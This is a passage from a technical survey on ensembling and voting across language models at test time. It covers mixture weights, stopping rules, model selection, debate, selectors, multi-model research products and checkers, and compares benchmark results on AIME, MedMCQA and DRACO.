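for every question and every wrong answer $a$, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If $y_q=1$, the right side is zero, so no wrong answer may be ahead of the correct one. If $y_q=0$, the constant $m$ is large enough that the inequality always holds. Such problems can be very hard in general, but free software solves them for about ten models and a thousand questions.

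Usually a range of weights gives the same best score. The method picks the weights that maximize the smallest lead among the questions counted as correct. In the example, $w=80\%$ gives a smallest lead of 4 percentage points and $w=39\%$ gives one of nearly 13, so the method picks 39%. Larger leads matter in practice because a real vote has a limited number of samples.

### When to stop sampling

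The same paper gives a rule for deciding when a vote has enough samples. After each new answer, it estimates the probability $P$ that the current leader is the most likely answer. The estimate comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Its parameters are each answer's count plus one, and 0.3 for all the answers not yet seen. A program draws 1,000 sets of probabilities from this distribution, and $P$ is the proportion of sets in which the current leader has the highest probability.

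If $s$ different answers have appeared so far, the evidence for the leader is approximately

$$\text{BF}=s\,\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

This is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the data, here that the leading answer is the most likely one and that it isn't. Sampling stops when the factor reaches a chosen threshold, or after 100 samples. One answer gives a factor of about 14, two identical answers about 37, and three identical answers about 89, while a three-to-two split gives only about 4. With a threshold of 50, sampling would stop after three identical answers but continue after the split.

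With this rule, GPT-OSS-20B needed an average of three samples on MATH-500 to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed hundred. Token use fell proportionally less than the number of samples, because the rule stops early mostly on easy questions, which have short solutions. The rule also works for mixtures, but it only tests whether the leading answer would remain the most common with more samples. If a model repeats the same mistake, the vote stops early on a wrong answer.

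### What the optimized mixtures gained

Komiyama and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models and collected at least 80 answers from each model to each question it attempted. Their best-known mixture takes 70% of its samples from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model. Its limit on AIME 2025 is 93.3%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 83.3% for Phi-4-reasoning.

The mixture solves one more of the thirty problems than GPT-OSS-20B alone, problem 30, whose answer is 240. GPT-OSS-20B gave this answer in only 14 of 85 samples and more often answered 188. Phi-4-reasoning gave 240 in 48 of 160 samples, more often than any other answer. About 20% of the mixture's samples are correct, which is enough to win the vote because the wrong answers are scattered. The mixture also still solves three problems that GPT-OSS-20B gets right and Phi-4-reasoning gets wrong. Neither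 model gave the correct answer to problem 15 in their 245 combined samples, and both most often answered 147.

A lead of one problem is not statistically significant, and the team fitted the weights to the same thirty problems it used to measure the score. Another of the eleven models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, also has a limit of 90.0% and scores 85.8% with a single sample, about 11 points more than GPT-OSS-20B.

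On GPQA-Diamond, the program gave 95% of the weight to the three strongest of five models and split the other 5% between the two weakest. That mixture beat every individual model once it had five or more samples per question, but the program had again fitted the weights to the test itself.

A fairer test used AIME 2024 to set the weights and AIME 2025 to measure the result. It covered all 165 possible groups of three from eleven models. The mixture did at least as well as its best member in 106 groups (64%) and worse in the other 59. The paper doesn't separate ties from wins. A mixture can tie by giving nearly all the weight to its best member, and ties are likely anyway with only thirty problems. The result shows that learned weights often avoid a loss, but it doesn't measure how often they produce a gain.

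These figures also leave out the unreadable answers that the team discarded, which a user would still pay for. Some impossible answers remained in the count. On problem 22, Phi-4-reasoning's most common answer was 60671, although AIME answers never exceed 999. A stricter parser would have rejected that answer and might have raised the model's score by one problem.

### Choosing members by what they add

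Setting a model's weight to zero removes it from the vote, so weighting is also a way to choose models. But a user who can afford to run only five of twelve models has to choose them without first paying for answers from all twelve. The obvious choice is the five most accurate.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that this is the best choice for yes/no questions if the models' errors are independent. A less accurate model is then equivalent to a more accurate one with some of its answers flipped at random. For example, randomly flipping a third of the answers of a model that is wrong 20% of the time produces one that is wrong 40% of the time. A group could therefore do anything with the more accurate model that it can do with the less accurate one.

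With correlated errors, the second-best model may mostly repeat what the best one has already contributed. Turkmen and colleagues therefore measure a candidate by its mutual information with the correct answer, given the votes already available. This is the amount by which the candidate's vote reduces the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Their method starts with the most informative model and keeps adding whichever model reduces the uncertainty most. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $X_j$ the candidate's vote, $X_S$ the votes of the models already chosen, and $E_j$ and $E_S$ record which of those votes are wrong, the gain is

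$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_S)=I(Y;X_j)-I(X_j;X_S)+I(E_j;E_S),$$

provided the pattern of errors doesn't depend on whether the correct answer is yes or no. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes votes that the group could already predict. The last term is positive because a known pattern of errors helps in interpreting the votes. For instance, if one model is wrong only when another is wrong too, it must be right whenever the two disagree.

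On MedMCQA, the four most accurate models all came from OpenAI. The new method took the top two, then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from three other developers. A simpler method that used only the first two terms favored variety too much. After the best model, which was 83% accurate, it added two that were only 66% and 67% accurate.

| System | MedMCQA, five models | MMLU, six models |
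|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 82.9% | 84.9% |
| Most accurate models, plain vote | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Models chosen by information gained | 83.7% | 85.9% |

The gains over the plain vote are 0.7 and 0.4 points, about the same as or smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. The method also replaced the plain vote among the chosen models with a lookup. For each pattern of votes, such as yes-yes-no-yes-no, it gave the answer that had been correct more often in the labelled data. The gains therefore don't come from selection alone, and selection may help an ordinary vote less.

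The lookup works poorly for large groups. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of yes and no, but the team had only 8,000 labelled queries to learn them from. With all thirteen models, accuracy fell to 82.9%, two points below the best model alone.

Better selection can also reduce a limit that more models cannot remove. In the Gaussian copula model, where each model is wrong when its hidden score falls below a cut-off, suppose every model has accuracy $\alpha$ and every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$. Turkmen and colleagues show that even an unlimited number of models would still be wrong on a share

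$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

of the questions, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.55, the average they found on MedMCQA, this is about 13%. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 would lower it to about 6%.

### Weights without labelled questions

Agreement between models can reveal their accuracy without an answer key. Suppose three models answer two-option questions and make independent errors. Two models with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ satisfies

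$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

If the three pairs agree on 70%, 54% and 52.5% of the questions, the left sides are 0.40, 0.08 and 0.05. For the model in the first two pairs, $(2p-1)^2=0.40\times0.08/0.05=0.64$, so its accuracy is 90%, assuming it does better than chance. The same calculation gives 75% and 55% for the other two models.

This method can be badly wrong when models share errors. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and the other two are identical copies that are 75% accurate. The copies always agree with each other, and they agree with the better model 70% of the time. The method then estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the better model is 70% accurate.

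Ai and colleagues use this idea in two ways. One fits the accuracies that best explain all the agreement rates. The other first combines the answers without labels, treats the result as a provisional answer key, and scores each model against it. Both then apply the formula for $K$ options. With GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, they gave the same results:

| Test | Plain vote | Weights from agreement | Best model alone |
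|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which of two replies is better) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat a plain vote on all three tests and the best single model on two, by about half a point each. Ai and colleagues don't consider the best model a fair comparison, because identifying it would require labelled questions. The weights did not fully protect the vote from weaker models. Adding four from the same families lowered the weighted vote's score on MMLU from 90.4% to at most 88.6%.

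Votes can also be weighted by each model's confidence, such as the probability it assigned to its own text. Yao, Gastpar and colleagues point out in *Joint Consistency* (2026) that such scores often can't be compared between models. ModelSwitch avoids this problem by using the consistency of each model's answers, but a model can be consistently wrong.

Yao and colleagues have a separate model judge the solutions instead. In the simpler version, the judge estimates the probability that each solution is correct, and this becomes the weight of its vote. Their own method also shows the judge pairs of solutions and asks which is better. It favours answers whose solutions do well in these comparisons. They tested both versions on published solutions from between 15 and 58 models per contest, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. These are the results using half of the available solutions:

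| Contest | Average single answer | Plain vote | Judge's weights | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 69.7% | 94.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 86.0% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 58.3% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 87.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% |

Most of the improvement over a single answer came from the plain vote. The judge's weights added between 1.0 and 2.7 percentage points. The first column is an average over all the models, so the table doesn't show whether the vote beat the best single model.

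Judging helped more when the solutions came from weak models. With the twenty lowest-scoring models on AIME 2025, a plain vote scored 71.5%, a vote weighted by the judge 77.7%, and the version with comparisons 82.3%. But some of this gain probably comes from adding a stronger model, since a judge that is better at mathematics than the models it assesses adds its own knowledge.

### How much data the weights need, and for how long they last

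The methods differ greatly in how much labelled data they need and in how much work it takes to replace a model.

| Method | Labelled questions | Work needed to replace a model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | enough to measure each model's accuracy, ideally hundreds | measure the new model; the other weights stay the same |
| Best-of-∞ | 30 in the AIME transfer test | sample the new model many times on each question and recalculate all the weights |
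| Selection by information gained | about 6,700 and 8,000 yes/no queries | run the new model on all of them and repeat the selection |
| Weights from agreement | none, but many unlabelled questions | run the new model on those questions and estimate all the accuracies again |
| Judge's weights | none | none |

Small samples make log-odds weights unreliable. With thirty labelled questions, the weight of a model that is 90% accurate has a standard error of about 0.6, so the estimate could easily be as low as 1.6 or as high as 2.8. A model that happens to get all thirty right receives an infinite weight and decides every question. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each model's record, which reduces the infinite weight to 3.4.

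Best-of-∞ can learn weights from few problems, but it needs many answers to each. On AIME 2025, weights learned from five problems came close to the limit of the best single model, although the score covered all thirty problems, including those five. Adding a new model to a mixture fitted on thirty problems, with 80 answers to each, requires 2,400 new answers. The old models' answers can be reused, but the models' weights may change, because the new model can make one of them redundant or supply correct votes that another was missing.

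Weights can also become outdated even if the models don't change. The transfer test used the same models on questions from the next year's edition of the same contest, and more than a third of the mixtures did worse than their best member.

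## Voting across models as a way to spend test-time compute

After drawing a few answers to a question, a user can spend more money on additional samples from the same model, samples from another model, a longer chain of reasoning, one answer from a stronger model, or a better way of choosing among the answers. The best choice depends on why the current answer might be wrong and whether there is a way to check it.

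### More samples from the same model

With more samples, coverage keeps growing long after voted accuracy has levelled off. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that coverage after $k$ samples roughly follows

$$c\approx e^{ak^b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to each model and test. If coverage is 50% with one sample and $b=-0.5$, it reaches 71% with four samples, 84% with 16 and 92% with 64. The correct answers that a vote misses are probably not just lucky guesses. The team read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that had ended in the right answer, and the reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them.

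Most questions stop benefiting from more samples well before average voted accuracy peaks. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested four models on seven benchmarks with up to 128 samples per question. For each benchmark, they compared the number of samples that gave the highest overall voted accuracy with the number that was best for each question. On average, a question needed 6% to 50% of the overall number, depending on the model and benchmark.

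This is because accuracy improves slowly on a minority of questions, which pulls the overall number up. On other questions, the answer stays right or wrong however many samples the model produces, and on some, accuracy falls with more samples. The researchers needed the correct answers to work this out, but they also trained a small predictor that estimates the right number of samples from the model's internal activity before the model starts to write. The predictor cut running time and memory use by more than half and changed accuracy by less than 2%.

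Saving samples on these questions makes a vote cheaper, but it can't correct the ones on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

### A budget for two models with different prices

Adding a second model can raise the accuracy at which voting levels off. An invented test of 100 questions illustrates the value of this when the models have different prices. Model A costs 1 cent per sample and model B costs 4 cents. Both are right 80% of the time on 60 of the questions. On another 20, A is right 40% of the time and B 80%, and on the last 20, A is right 80% of the time and B 40%. Each model gives the same wrong answer every time it misses a particular question, and the two models' wrong answers differ.

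Each model alone is 72% accurate with one sample and approaches 80% with many samples. A mixture that takes between 20% and 80% of its samples from model A approaches 100%.

Sixteen samples from A cost 16 cents and score 83.9%. Spending another 16 cents on A lowers the score to 82.6%, because the extra votes make its wrong answers more certain to win on its 20 weak questions. Spending the money on four samples from B raises the score to 89.8%. With 32 cents per question to divide freely, the results are:

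| Samples bought | A's weak questions | B's weak questions | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 from A | 12.8% | over 99.9% | 82.6% |
| 16 from A, 4 from B | 49.4% | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| 8 from A, 6 from B | 85.6% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 4 from A, 7 from B | 98.0% | 73.6% | 94.2% |
| 8 from B | 96.7% | 29.0% | 83.1% |

The best split spends three quarters of the money on the expensive model, B. A's samples are cheap, but too many of them would outvote B on the questions A usually gets wrong. A stronger model that cost 32 cents per answer would have to be right 96.6% of the time to match this split.

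The example is generous to mixing, because real models share some of their weaknesses.

### Longer reasoning or more votes

A model can also continue its reasoning instead of starting again. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared the two options in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, using three small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. To extend a model's reasoning, they inserted the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

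On GSM8K, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and scored 82.2%. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The same 16,000 tokens are enough for about forty separate solutions of normal length, and a vote among those scored about 92%. The pattern was similar on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the spread of the answers. They sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and found that the answers became more varied. Some variety can help a model that is stuck on a wrong answer, but too much scatters its answers away from the correct one. A single long attempt returns just one of these scattered answers, whereas a vote can combine many.

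Their experiment forced models to continue past the point where they would have stopped. The result is best read as evidence against prolonging one attempt after the model has reached its answer. It doesn't show that training a model to reason for longer is a poor use of computation. The experiment also covered only three models, none with more than 8 billion parameters.

Parallel attempts also save time, since they can run at the same time and the wait is only as long as the slowest one takes. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had a reasoning model skip its long chain of thought and write many short solutions in parallel. Selecting among these solutions gave better results than other methods with similar waiting times, and better results than one full-length attempt.

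For large tasks, the main benefit may be saving time. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic compared one copy of the model with teams of copies that shared work and sent each other messages. On ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild an existing program from scratch, a team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times faster than one copy, but used more tokens to get there. By the end of the run, the scores had converged.

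### Debate

A debate between models usually ends in a vote on their revised answers, so it is worthwhile only if that vote is more accurate than one taken before the models read each other's work.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting, using five copies of one model on seven tests. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 small open-weight models and used as many answers in the vote as in the debate. It also formed 80 groups of three different models and compared each group's debate with a vote among nine fresh answers from the same three models.

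| Setting | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Copies of one model, average of 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Three different models, average of 80 groups | – | 88.4% | 89.4% |

The debate scores in the top two rows are the best of nine set-ups. The votes in those rows used only the five opening answers, so they took much less compute. In the last row, the difference between the exact averages is 1.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.61. The debates among copies of one model took 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the votes, mainly because each copy reread the others' answers.

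Choi and colleagues explain this mathematically by representing a model's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. They assume that each answer the model reads adds one to the matching count. Suppose a model starts with ten counts, four of them for the correct answer, and reads five answers that are each right 40% of the time. On average, it adds two counts to the correct answer and three to the others. The correct answer then has six of fifteen counts, which is still 40%. A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale. An individual debate can move the models towards or away from the correct answer, but their average accuracy across debates stays the same. Their answers also become more alike, so fewer independent errors can cancel out in the final vote.

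The weak point of this argument is its assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Sound reasoning might convince a model more often than faulty reasoning does. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes both the martingale result and a rival theory, in which Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions.

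Ferreira and colleagues found that debates corrected more answers than they made wrong. Groups of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities in their opening round, compared with 42.9% for groups made of copies of one model. But nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange, and sampling new answers and voting on them worked at least as well.

Their automatically graded tests were arithmetic, GSM8K and multiple-choice questions. Medina's pilot of DASE on contest mathematics favored debate instead, so debate may help more on harder problems, but one small pilot is weak evidence for that.

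### Letting a model choose the answer

A selector is a model that reads all the candidate answers and picks one. Unlike a vote, it can pick an answer that appeared only once. *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (Song and Zhu, 2026) compared selectors with plain votes on 60 AIME problems, using five model sizes to write the solutions and five to select among them.

With five samples or fewer, the selector could do better than the vote. Three votes for three different numbers provide little information, so a model's own judgement can help. As the number of samples grew, the vote became more reliable and the selector's advantage disappeared. Song and Zhu put the change at about 12 samples. They base that figure on how much each method gained when a larger model wrote the solutions, so it isn't the exact point where the two accuracies cross.

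On this evidence, a user with three or four answers might spend extra money on a selector, while a user with twenty could take the most common answer. A selector much stronger than the models whose answers it reads could remain useful with more answers, but the user could also ask it to solve the problem directly.

### The case for networks of models

The AI researcher Andrew Trask expects combining models to yield much more than a few extra points on a mathematics test. He argued in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* (June 2026) that the most capable system will from now on always be a network of models from different developers.

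He observes that different models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel when the models are combined with suitable weights. He says this worked so reliably in machine-learning research that conferences stopped accepting it as a way to set records, and that many researchers then forgot about it. He also reports that a combination he built scored higher than any of the leading models at the time on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

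Trask's main argument for why the lead should last is what he calls the Hydra effect. When a company releases a stronger model, the network can add it and become stronger too. Trask compares this to the early internet, which absorbed each new mainframe computer that might have rivalled it. He also expects networks to be cheaper, because a router can send each question to a small model that specializes in its subject. Calling many models at once delays the start of the reply, but he argues that the text then arrives as fast as it would from any single model.

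His leading example was Fusion, a product that OpenRouter had just launched. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one interface. As Thomas explains in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, several models research the user's question in parallel, with access to web search. A judge model then compares their replies, listing points of agreement, contradictions and gaps, and a final model uses this analysis to write one answer.

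OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from the search company Perplexity. Each task asks for a written report, which a language model grades against about 39 criteria. According to *DRACO* (2026), the criteria cover factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer in all the combinations below.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
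| Claude Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 + a second run of Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |

Three cheaper models combined came within a point of Fable 5 at half the cost. Thomas says requests often take two to three times as long with Fusion. The scores for Fable 5 cover only 93 of the 100 tasks because its content filters blocked the other seven.

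In the table, adding GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 gained 8.8 points over Opus alone, while adding a second run of Opus gained 6.7, about three quarters as much. Much of the benefit therefore came from doing the research twice and merging the results, as in the Self-MoA experiments. Thomas draws a similar conclusion about the merging step.

OpenRouter didn't report a run of Fable 5 merged with itself. If self-merging raised Fable 5's score by four points, less than it raised Opus's, Fable 5 would beat the top combination. A fair test of the cheap combination would likewise need several runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, merged by Opus.

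Trask counts combining Opus with itself among the cheap ways to match Fable 5, but this example weakens his argument about who will hold the lead, because any company can run its own model twice and merge the answers without joining a network. The Hydra effect does hold in one sense. A network that could find the best weights would never do worse than its strongest member, because it could give that member all the weight. In practice the weights come from past questions and may not suit new ones, as Komiyama and colleagues showed in their transfer test. One reader of the essay also objected that companies could forbid customers to combine their models with others.

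Spending the extra money on a single model might also have worked better. Thomas suggests that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher if it had been allowed more searches. In Anthropic's own test, with maximum effort and about a million tokens per task, Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. That is 21.6 points above OpenRouter's figure for the same model. But the two tests used different graders, and changing the grader alone can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points. The comparison therefore can't show that longer research beats Fusion, only that OpenRouter's figure for Opus alone doesn't measure the best Opus can do. On the same leaderboard, under nearly the same conditions, the stronger Claude Mythos 5 scored 86.4%, so a better model added about six points.

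LiteLLM's *Model Fusion*, another company's test of its own product, used 21 command-line tasks. A combination of Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 solved 14, and Fable 5 alone solved nine. Even if the combination also solved all nine of those, the gain of five tasks would not be statistically significant ($p=0.0625$). The baseline again had only one attempt.

Fusion's results are good evidence for merging research reports, where voting is of no use. They don't test voting, so they provide little evidence about whether different models should vote on a number. Two reports can each meet criteria that the other misses, and a model that merges them can collect the points from both, whereas a mathematics problem has one answer, so there is nothing to combine.

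### What a reliable checker changes

If a program can check whether an answer is correct, one correct sample is enough and no vote is needed. Accuracy then equals coverage (the share of problems that at least one sample solves), which keeps growing with more samples. This applies to proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and to code that a good set of tests can check.

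In the budget example, eight samples from model A cost 8 cents, and at least one is right 98.3% of the time on the questions where A is weak. With a checker to pick out the right answer, the total score is 99.7%, higher than the best mixture achieved by voting at four times the price. Model A's most common wrong answers no longer matter, because the checker rejects them however often they appear.

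A second model is still useful where the first almost never succeeds. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. On a problem that A solves once in 1,000 attempts at 1 cent each, and B once in 20 attempts at 4 cents each, a success costs $10 from A and 80 cents from B. Users rarely know these probabilities in advance, so they have reason to try several models before spending heavily on one.

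Brown and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. Five attempts per bug cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6%, while one attempt per bug by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 in total and fixed 26.7%. These models are old, but several attempts by a cheap model, with a checker, can still fix more bugs for less money than one attempt by an expensive model.

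The checker has to be good. Tests for code often let some wrong programs through, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that more attempts cannot fix this. Suppose that correct attempts always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability $f$. The first attempt to pass is then correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If a tenth of wrong programs pass, a model that is right 20% of the time can never do better than 71%, while one that is right 80% of the time reaches 98%. Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed. When they counted a wrong program as a cost, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

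Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming problems in one benchmark had tests that failed at least one solution known to be correct. Lean avoids both faults for the statement it is given, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

### Which mathematics questions are left for voting

The hardest mathematics tests with short answers are now nearly solved. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems by research mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 98%, so voting could add at most two points.

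Other models contributed little even when there was more room for them to do so. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of FrontierMath, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, found that all the other models together had solved only 13 problems, or 5%, that neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had solved.

Harder tests now use open problems, whose answers nobody knows. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems from those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that Erdős problems were among the first open math problems that AI solved, and companies have since released major results as machine-checked proofs.

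Voting on whether such a conjecture is true would not help, because mathematicians want a proof, and once Lean accepts one, the other attempts don't matter. Using different models could still help, because one may find a proof that the others miss. Dividing $300 among five models is better than spending it all on one if it gives higher coverage, meaning a greater chance that at least one attempt produces a valid proof.

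Requiring a proof can also expose a mistake that models share. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a problem that models kept getting wrong. The problem's author thought the models had assumed something plausible without trying to prove it, and that attempting a proof would have shown them the truth was more subtle.

Voting is still useful for calculations that end in a short answer, are hard to check, and that the available models often get wrong. Examples include applied problems in physics or engineering, and contest-level mathematics for users who run small open-weight models on their own computers. A strong model could write some of these solutions in Lean instead, but translating an applied problem into a formal statement takes work and can introduce errors.

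Factual questions are less suitable, even when the answer is short. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that voting among a model's own samples didn't consistently improve its accuracy on such questions. Voting did reduce false answers, but mainly because the winning reply was more often "I don't know". Sampling a model again can't supply a fact it never learned, so the money is better spent on another model or a web search.
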